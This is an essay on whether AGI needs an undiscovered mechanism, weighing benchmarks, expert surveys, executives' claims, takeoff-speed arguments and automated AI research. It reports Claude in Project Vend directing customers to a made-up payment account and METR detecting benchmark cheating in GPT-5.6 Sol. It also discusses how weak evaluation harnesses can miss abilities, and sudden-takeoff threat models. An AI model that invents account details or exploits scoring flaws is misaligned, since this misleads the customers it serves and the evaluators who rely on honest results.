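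ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If every model lacked a mechanism that a workday requires, the best one should not be so far ahead. Its lead could come from applying known methods better, though outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic has found something new.

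Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. It argues that ordinary benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. In November, Hong tested newer models, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

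An average of 65% is hard to translate into an amount of useful work. A report with two-thirds of the required qualities might need an hour of editing or contain an error that forces someone to start again.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic tried a longer assignment in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. For a time, Claude told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for them,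 Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer Sonnet models and gave them better tools, including customer records and a clearer view of costs. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then mostly made a profit, but the agent still judged unusual proposals poorly. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. After hearing about shoplifting, it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

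These models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The trial is more useful for comparing the causes of those mistakes. The checking rule and the customer records were ordinary software, and they helped with mistakes that had looked like a lack of business sense. Because Anthropic changed the model at the same time, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the model. The return of the discounts looks like a failure to retain a lesson, which is closer to the problem of continual learning.

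### More code, but few extra releases

Companies have adopted AI faster in programming than in any other occupation, and two studies from 2026 measured its effect on output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

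According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple bottleneck could produce those numbers. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, they can make about 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The real process is more complicated, since some steps overlap and some extra code may not be worth releasing. But the calculation shows that a large increase in coding speed can lead to a much smaller increase in releases without any defect in the model.

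This problem is only partly organisational, though. Companies keep human reviewers because they don't trust agents to approve their own changes. An AGI could presumably review and test the code too, which would remove much of the bottleneck. If a company still insisted on human review after agents had become better at it, the problem would be entirely organisational.

### What a better model would change

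Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to settle claims, and the agent mishandles one in ten. The company then replaces the agent's model with a better one and changes nothing else.

If the trouble was mainly in the organisation, a better model will help the agent prepare decisions faster or more accurately, but customers won't get their money much sooner because the files will still wait for a manager's signature. A competitor that reorganised its approvals would gain more from the same model. If the trouble was in the software around the model, many of the same claims will still go wrong. An agent that can't open the folder with the repair estimates will still lack them after an upgrade, though a better model may detect that something is missing and request it. Giving the old model access to the folder should fix those claims.

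If the model itself was at fault, it may only need more training of a known kind, and the errors should decrease when it is upgraded. If the model lacks a piece that researchers haven't discovered, one kind of error should persist through several upgrades, even when the agent has the right files and permissions.

Slow adoption can't explain the failures on the benchmarks, because no manager holds up a file in ORGWorld and Epoch AI's graders don't have to change how their company works. Some of those failures may still be due to the harness. The gap between code and releases is poor evidence for a missing piece, because reviews and approvals could explain most of it.

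Many failures have shrunk as models have improved. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job with AI, which failed every task. In October, the leading models scored 65% on the larger set of tasks, but the tasks weren't the same, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", even though METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A missing piece is relatively likely to involve judgement, so improvement there matters more than another gain in coding.

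Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that AI's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. An invented payment account would have been a typical failure in 2025. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI if AGI is defined only by intellectual work on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important areas.

Cheating is an exception to the general improvement. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring may still be able to do the task, so the cause may be what training rewarded. Amodei acknowledged the same difficulty with tasks that nobody can check automatically. METR's evaluation-design task suggests that some skill from automatically checked tasks carries over to these, but Naam's figures suggest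 that it carries over slowly.

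## What researchers and company leaders believe

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took this as support for LeCun, who had said a month earlier that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

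### What AAAI asked, and whom

AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The introduction doesn't give the number of people who received the questionnaire, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% (about 260 people) answered those on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other physical agents. The 76% figure may therefore describe a smaller group than the 475 people mentioned in news reports.

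Some of those reports also changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% doubted that scaling up large language models would work, while TechSpot reports that they doubted the value of more computing power and data for current models. The original phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader than either. But under any of these wordings, the answers don't show whether respondents think a mechanism is missing. Someone who expects to build an AGI by connecting language models to existing planning programs and databases could believe that every piece is known and still answer "very unlikely", because that plan takes more than scaling.

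In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presents this as a verdict that neural networks alone won't be enough. But symbolic AI dates from the 1950s. These respondents think the field has neglected a known piece, which fits the assembly scenario at least as well as the missing-piece one. Many of them were also judging the importance of their own speciality, since 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their research.

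The 24 researchers on AAAI's panel were less definite than the headlines. Their chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether AGI needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods. The chapter on physical agents suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks". Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, is more sceptical. She told IBM, in *Beyond big models*, that models must "truly understand, not just predict", which mostly restates the disagreement over scaling.

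"Current approaches" also means something different every year. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and some respondents may have had GPT-4 in mind. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defines the term better, as techniques that are already known and involve no "qualitatively new ideas", but people could still argue about whether reasoning models involved such an idea.

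Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change researchers' forecasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation.

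No large survey from 2026 seems to include a question about missing breakthroughs. A good question would be whether a team with plenty of money and time could build AGI, as defined in the survey, using only methods published before a certain date. The answers would separate people who think scaling isn't enough from people who think the known methods aren't enough.

### The announcements of September 2026

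When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing," according to Spyglass. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had argued that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*, 2026).

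Brockman's views on how the systems work are more relevant to the two scenarios than his announcement is. In the spring, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". This claim about mechanisms puts him firmly in the assembly camp. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he added that it is a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad. He cares whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. To answer him, a critic would therefore have to show that Astra fails to adapt, not just that its weights stay fixed.

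Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared on September 6 that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On August 26, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A system that is general only for certain tasks isn't general in the usual sense. Because Huang defines AGI so loosely, his statements provide no evidence about whether a mechanism is missing.

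Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Norvig later contributed to the AGI chapter of AAAI's report. The two positions are compatible, because a person can call the models of 2023 general and still doubt that scaling them up will produce something as capable as a human. Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project, applies a stricter standard. He told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

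### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them in continual learning, memory, long-term reasoning and planning, and more efficient context windows, which would store only what is important, as the brain does. He also said a system needs world models to plan over long periods in the real world. He thought scaling up existing ideas might be enough, though he would bet against it if pushed. He was sure that large general-purpose models will be a key part of AGI, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

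His list is close to the one in AAAI's report, which The Decoder summarises as long-term planning, continual learning, memory for episodes and causal reasoning. People who disagree about the two scenarios mostly agree about which abilities are weak, but not about whether fixing them takes a new mechanism. Hassabis's answer on continual learning could support either side. He said that DeepMind's game-playing programs had already learned new things on top of what they knew, and that the question is whether those methods can be combined with large models. If they can, his "breakthrough" may be a new combination of pieces that DeepMind has had since 2017.

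Hassabis's definition of AGI is unusually demanding, as his general-relativity test suggests. It requires physical skill and every cognitive ability that any human has shown, including inventing a new genre of art. By that standard, he thought AGI was five to ten years away. The mathematical results of 2026 would not necessarily change his mind, since he had already said that solving a conjecture is much easier than coming up with an important one. But the breakthroughs he expects may only be necessary for this kind of AGI. He and Brockman might disagree much less if they both used the definition in OpenAI's charter.

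Two reports by researchers at Google DeepMind seem to conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future, both because this is the most plausible route and because it is practical to plan for. A year later, Genewein and colleagues wrote of a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe, which they describe as already including reasoning and tools, is insufficient for AGI. They cite no survey, and their own summary says more cautiously that it is "unclear" whether today's paradigm is sufficient or can be extended.

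The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the paradigm from paradigm shifts. They count continual learning, working memory and nearly unlimited context as evolutions, since large research communities are already working on them with frontier-scale models. A completely new architecture, for example, would be a shift. They expect AGI to need some of the evolutions. But many researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for decades without solving it, so an "evolution" may still depend on an undiscovered mechanism. The consensus they describe is therefore compatible with both scenarios.

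### Definitions and mechanisms

| Person | Date | Has AGI arrived? | Does it need a new mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | 2026 | Yes, in his personal view | No |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | September 2026 | Yes, with the first large language models | No |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Not yet | Probably not |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | No | Probably one or two |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | No | Yes, a way to generalise as well as people do |
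| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | No | Continual learning, among other things |
| Richard Sutton | 2025 | No | Yes, agents that learn from their own experience |
| Yann LeCun | February 2025 | No | Yes, learned world models and planning |

The people at the top of the table disagree mainly about definitions. Amodei and Brockman, for example, both expect known methods to be enough for AGI but differ over whether it is already here. Amodei's standard is what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is much higher than being useful at most jobs. He told Patel that he was about 90% confident of seeing this within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take only one to three.

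Amodei and Sutskever disagree about mechanisms. Sutskever told Patel that current methods would keep improving but stop short of a system that learns like a person, which he expected in five to twenty years. A shared definition of AGI wouldn't settle this disagreement, and it wouldn't resolve Sutton's and LeCun's objections either. Both think the leading companies are training the wrong kind of system, but they would replace it with different things.

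Gary Marcus is harder to place because he thinks AI needs a particular mechanism, symbolic models of the world, but proposes to test its abilities. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten tasks, including mastering a new video game, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AGI Society notes that they regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, and that Marcus referred to the tasks when he answered Huang. If a system passed, Marcus would presumably have to concede a good deal about AGI, though he could still say that symbols had been the missing piece.

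### Who has changed position

Brockman has changed his mind about memory. He told Stratechery that two years earlier people at OpenAI would have said agents needed extremely long context windows, but that shorter windows and a scratchpad had since gone "unreasonably far". This is one of the few cases where someone has dropped a supposed requirement because a simpler combination of known parts worked.

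François Chollet said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because everyone was now working on language models. That December, OpenAI's o3 did very well on a test he had designed, and he called it a surprising and important advance that should change people's intuitions about AI. But he also took it as proof that progress needs new ideas, since no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. People who think the pieces already exist can reply that the components of reasoning models were already known, so the result did not settle whether one was missing.

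Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that coding agents had been of little use on his project, which was an unusual one. By January 2026 he was writing that agents produced about 80% of his code. He had changed his view of how much agents could do with the mechanisms they already had.

Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI while it scaled up its GPT models, now thinks that scaling needs to give way to research. His evidence was that models did well on difficult tests but generalised far worse than people. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. That was a fair description of many agents in 2025, but newer models are much better at long programming tasks, so this part of his case is now weaker.

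### Interests and track records

Many of these people have money at stake. Huang sells the chips that AI companies train on, and Fortune notes that predictions of AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on computing hardware and energy. OpenAI used to have a reason to be careful about using the term AGI, because its agreement with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached it. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery said he thought the term was no longer in the agreement. If so, OpenAI can now announce AGI more easily.

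Hassabis objects to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain" and asked why a company that believed AGI was close would bother with advertising. But his own position also suits Google. In the same interview, he said Google's depth of research talent is an advantage because the company can pursue scaling and new ideas at once. That advantage is worth more if AGI still needs breakthroughs.

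Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops world models, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, needs investors to believe that its larger rivals don't already have all the pieces. Academics have a less direct interest. AAAI acknowledges that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop. Academic researchers therefore have more to contribute if AGI depends on ideas than if it depends on computing power.

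Opinions deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest. This applies to Amodei's doubt about tasks that can't be checked automatically, and to the suggestion in a report written largely by academics that most of the building blocks for physical agents may already exist. Company leaders have seen unreleased models, so they may know something their critics don't, but outsiders can't check this.

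Neither side has a good forecasting record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Amodei's forecast that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" is hard to score, since "could" is consistent with almost any outcome. Among sceptics, LeCun said in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even "GPT-5000". Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Some of the problems he described, such as made-up facts, lasted for years, but the essay was a poor guide to how much better the models would get.

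Surveying more experts doesn't necessarily make the answer more reliable. When Grace and her colleagues repeated their 2022 survey in 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved 13 years earlier. AAAI's respondents answered before Astra and the mathematical results of 2026, and nobody knows how many would say the same today.

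## What would tell the two scenarios apart

Surveys can show what researchers believe, but finding out who is right takes observations that the two scenarios predict differently. The evidence so far suggests five:

| Observation | If every piece is known | If a piece is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures after upgrades to the model and the harness | Every kind of failure becomes rarer | One related group of failures persists |
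| Months of practice at one job | The benefit keeps growing as models take better notes | The benefit levels off within days, even in new models |
| Training for an unfamiliar tool or occupation | Each takes less dedicated practice than the last | Developers keep having to build practice material for each |
| Ablation of the first AGI | Older methods can replace all the newer ones at a tolerable cost | At least one newer method has no substitute |
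| Pace of progress | Mostly continues existing trends | Stalls in some area, and may jump later |

A persistent group of failures is the easiest of these to look for today, but people can mistake a temporary failure for a persistent one. In July, Mantell and Stewart wrote that Epoch AI's board-game test suggested AI struggles to learn from experience. By October, practice was helping newer models at the same game. A failure should probably last through several model upgrades, over a year or more, before anyone attributes it to a missing mechanism.

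Sceptics also need to say beforehand which failure they expect to persist, because some weakness will always be the last to be fixed, and another may seem to persist by chance. Suppose someone tracks 20 unrelated kinds of failure, and each has a 20% chance of showing no improvement after an upgrade, purely through noise. The chance that a particular one shows no improvement after three upgrades in a row is 0.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 15%.

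The tests should use the best available harness (the software around a model), because results on ARC Prize's games showed how much it can matter. Developers should also have tried hard to fix the problem with known methods. If nobody has trained a model on a certain kind of task, its failures there are weak evidence of what training could achieve.

Byrnes (2025) predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that no language model will ever write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, however much developers improve the models' training and harnesses. A single success would refute this prediction, but failure would be harder to interpret because banks and courts may insist on dealing with a person.

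### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that an observation justifies. Let $A$ be the assembly scenario, $M$ the missing-piece scenario and $E$ the observation. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the observation. The second is how many times more likely the observation is under one scenario than under the other.

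All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts with even odds, then learns that an agent's errors at some job have halved after an upgrade. The result depends on how strongly each scenario predicted that:

| Chance of the observation under $A$ | Chance under $M$ | Probability of $A$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 72% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

When an observation is twice as likely under the assembly scenario, even odds become two to one in favor of that scenario. An observation that is almost equally likely under both scenarios barely changes the odds, however impressive it is. With the numbers in the top row, the probability of the assembly scenario would have dropped to 25% if the errors had not halved.

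Much of the progress of 2026 ranks near the bottom of the table as evidence against some sceptics, but near the top as evidence against others. Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving and then stop short of human-like learning, so another benchmark record fits his view. The same record is strong evidence against the claim that language models could never do the task. People who claim that the year's results refuted "the sceptics" should therefore specify which sceptics they mean.

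Three independent observations, each twice as likely under the assembly scenario, would raise its probability from 50% to 89%. But three benchmark scores that rise because one company released a better model are closer to a single observation.

### The missing gear

A sudden jump in ability doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a missing piece, because known pieces can produce jumps too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress since 2023 has sped up on three of four measures. The best fit for those three has separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Yet developers built reasoning models largely from published components. The transformer was much more of an invention, but its advantage over older networks grew gradually as computing budgets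 increased.

Some people expect a much larger jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes vastly more powerful when its last gear is added. A toy calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a system has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1, and its overall ability is the product of the scores. If nine parts score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.01, raising the tenth to 0.9 makes the system 90 times as capable. If its ability were the average of the scores instead, the same improvement would add only 11%.

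The main evidence that intelligence is more like a product comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are similar in many respects, but only humans do science. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, treats this as a sign that some addition made human intelligence much more general. This "missing gear" need not have been a great breakthrough in itself, since a small part can matter when the other parts are already in place. The wiki uses the term "secret sauce" for an addition that was a great breakthrough.

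AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the same idea under other names and finds it weak. It measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, happen at once. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, finding it might produce such a jump, but people have invented many simple things and large jumps have stayed rare. AI Impacts is also unsure that humans owe their success to better individual brains, because language lets them build on one another's discoveries.

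Another version of the argument is that a small improvement may matter a lot if it crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat is the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that when crossing a threshold is very valuable, people spend heavily to cross it early, so the first product to do so is expensive and the net gain is smaller than it looks. This reply is more convincing for boats, whose builders can see the island and know roughly what a better hull costs, than for an undiscovered mechanism, where nobody knows what to spend the money on. AI Impacts considers the whole question open.

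### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that progress would be gradual. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

Christiano argues that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If a project could take over the world economy, a project with half the budget could have made enormous profits six months earlier, and investors would have funded it. He also thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so their failure at it doesn't show what a slightly simpler brain could do if it were designed to be useful.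 AI developers want useful systems, so they will add general abilities as early as they can, even in a crude form.

A crucial piece could be missing even if AI progresses without a sudden jump. The first version of a new mechanism might do worse than the heavily tuned systems already on sale, then improve over several years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden progress, objects that nearly identical designs can behave very differently. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. Over 10,000 generations, the neutron population shrinks about 22,000-fold if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows about 22,000-fold if each leads to 1.001. The example depends on feedback, so it applies to AI mainly if AI systems make large improvements to their own successors.

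### Byrnes's case for a jump

Byrnes expects a jump even without that feedback. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human cortex has and language models lack, and that companies are making up for its absence with vast amounts of computation and engineering. He guesses that once somebody works out the core, training a human-level system from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card.

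In Byrnes's account, most of the work on a brain-like system would come before it looked impressive. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess, and few people would notice it until it could do something that language models can't. From that point, Byrnes estimates, it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to reach AI that far outperforms people in essentially every field. By his reading, the same stage takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models reach that level.

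Christiano's argument suggests that speed, scale and easy copying would make up for an AI's other weaknesses well before it reached human level, making progress to that level more gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. That bottleneck would have to let the system do impressive things but still hold it back through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

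Experience is a plausible candidate. AlphaZero could practise very quickly because it had exact rules and clear results. A system learning to run a business has no such rules, and it may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Byrnes expects parallel training to cut the time needed to a couple of weeks, but running more copies doesn't make customers decide sooner. His estimate also assumes that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he says he won't argue for in that essay.

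Smooth progress in language models is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he thinks the decisive research is happening elsewhere, on small experimental systems. That progress would count against his view only if it continued all the way to AGI.

### Warning time

If Christiano is right, weaker versions of dangerous systems will appear first, so safety researchers can study their failures and governments will have some time to react, though perhaps only a few years. If Byrnes is right, the leading companies' models will give little warning. He expects tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of system once its design was known, so watching the largest data centres would help only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if progress is sudden, safety methods would have to be ready in advance, without trial and error on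 the dangerous systems themselves.

The missing-piece scenario can therefore give people more time but less warning. In 2025 Byrnes thought AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, but he wants the safety work done while the new method still looks irrelevant. That is why he studies the human brain, the one such system researchers can already examine.

The assembly scenario doesn't guarantee much warning either. A better harness can greatly increase what a released model can do without new training, so outsiders would have no training run to detect. A safety test with a weak harness could miss an ability that a software update unlocks a week later. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing each model with the best harness they can build and retesting when better ones appear.

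### A rule for counting new pieces

When an AGI finally exists, both sides will be tempted to claim it. One will point out that the design descends from published work, and the other that it contains something new. They could prevent this by agreeing on a rule now:

1. Both sides choose a cut-off date, such as 1 January 2027, a definition of AGI and a panel of judges.
2. A mechanism, architecture or training method is known if a publication from before that date describes it well enough for a specialist to build it. A combination of known methods is also known, unless making them work together takes a new training method.
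3. When a system meets the definition, its developers give the panel a list of every later method it uses.
4. An independent team tries to build a system that meets the same definition without those methods. It gets two years and ten times the original computing budget.
5. If the team succeeds, the assembly scenario was right. If it fails, the panel adds the later methods back in different combinations, and the ones the team can't do without are new pieces.

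The factor of ten determines how big an invention has to be to count. The rectified linear unit would not have counted, because it made training only about six times faster in the AlexNet team's test on a small network. The transformer would have, since Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at 352-fold for 2023 compute budgets. By one estimate, the training behind reasoning models was worth about ten times as much computation, which is right at the threshold, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to treat such cases.

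The team rebuilds the whole system because removing one part at a time can mislead. Some parts work only together, and others have substitutes that are easy to overlook. Two years of failure wouldn't prove that no arrangement of known parts could work. Ten times a frontier budget is also more than anyone is likely to pay for this test, so the team might have to work with smaller systems and extrapolate.

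Under this rule, a method would count as known even if it appeared only in an old paper that nobody had read. The panel could then judge the assembly scenario correct on a technicality, so it should also record whether anyone had tried the method at scale before the cut-off date.

*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) tries to fix criteria in advance. It lists twelve requirements for AGI, with one public test for each, and says that a clearly unintelligent system that met all twelve would refute it. Since developers could build a system around public tests, a pass is meaningful only if they didn't know the tests, and nobody has reported such a pass. But Šprogar chose the requirements alone, and criteria can settle the dispute only if both sides accept them before they know the result. He requires, for example, that a system respond deterministically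 and that it start without knowledge of its environment. Someone who thinks pre-training is a good substitute for evolution will reject the requirement to start without knowledge before rejecting language models.

### Secret training methods

The rule also depends on developers disclosing their methods, at least to the panel, and companies have commercial reasons not to. OpenAI promises to keep reporting on its progress towards self-improving AI, but says it will balance this against protecting security and proprietary information.

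Secrecy weakens the evidence even when the results are public. In the invented example above, an observation had an 80% chance under the assembly scenario and a 40% chance under the missing-piece scenario. Suppose there is an even chance that some company has secretly found the missing piece since the cut-off date, which would raise the 40% to 80%. The average chance under the missing-piece scenario is then 60%, and the observation raises the probability of the assembly scenario to 57% instead of 67%.

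Outside reviewers can help, but so far they have worked with incomplete information. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weak point was a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR.

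A reviewer with full access would only have to report whether the system depends on anything from after the cut-off date, and would not have to publish a company's methods.

### Automated AI research

All this assumes that people will find the missing piece, if there is one. AI systems might find it instead, as research assistants or through the kind of automated search that Clune proposed. In July, staff from the major Western AI companies said in a signed statement, reproduced by Jack Clark, that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

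Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on them.

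Thomas Kwa of METR argues, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, that eight times as much code doesn't mean research is eight times as fast. Suppose coding used to take half a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests people now write a lot of code that wasn't worth the effort before.

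In November, METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled, and warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Such a large change doesn't show that AI is finding new mechanisms, because a company can also speed up by carrying out known ideas faster.

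The kind of work agents do is more informative. OpenAI sorted their output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share, while writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs had all grown. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar limit in contests to train small models quickly. One of the more original improvements applied a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer vision network to a transformer. It cut the record training time from 7.8 minutes to 7.2, and later records built on it. In several benchmarks from 2025, by contrast, agents found superficial speedups and no new algorithms. Those agents are much weaker than today's, so the result may no longer hold.

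Researchers would still need experiments to test better ideas. Suppose a company can run 50 serious training experiments a month and already has 500 ideas waiting. An AI that adds 5,000 more ideas of the same quality would not speed up discovery. If the AI can pick the promising ones, so that one experiment in 50 succeeds instead of one in 100, discoveries double from one every two months to one a month. These numbers are invented, but *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* makes the same point about today's research, where computation for experiments is scarcer than ideas. The paper also suggests that AI can search old papers and records of past experiments, which would help if the missing mechanism is already in a neglected publication.

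OpenAI acknowledges that computing power could become a tighter limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't all be due to agents. Running small experiments that need less computing power is only a partial solution, because some ideas, such as the transformer, show their full value only in large models. An agent that tested such ideas on small models might discard the right mechanism.

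If automated research works well despite these limits, the scenarios will differ much less in timing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people would need 20 years to find the missing piece. AI that makes every part of the search ten times faster would cut the delay to two years. If a quarter of those 20 years goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, the delay would be six and a half years.

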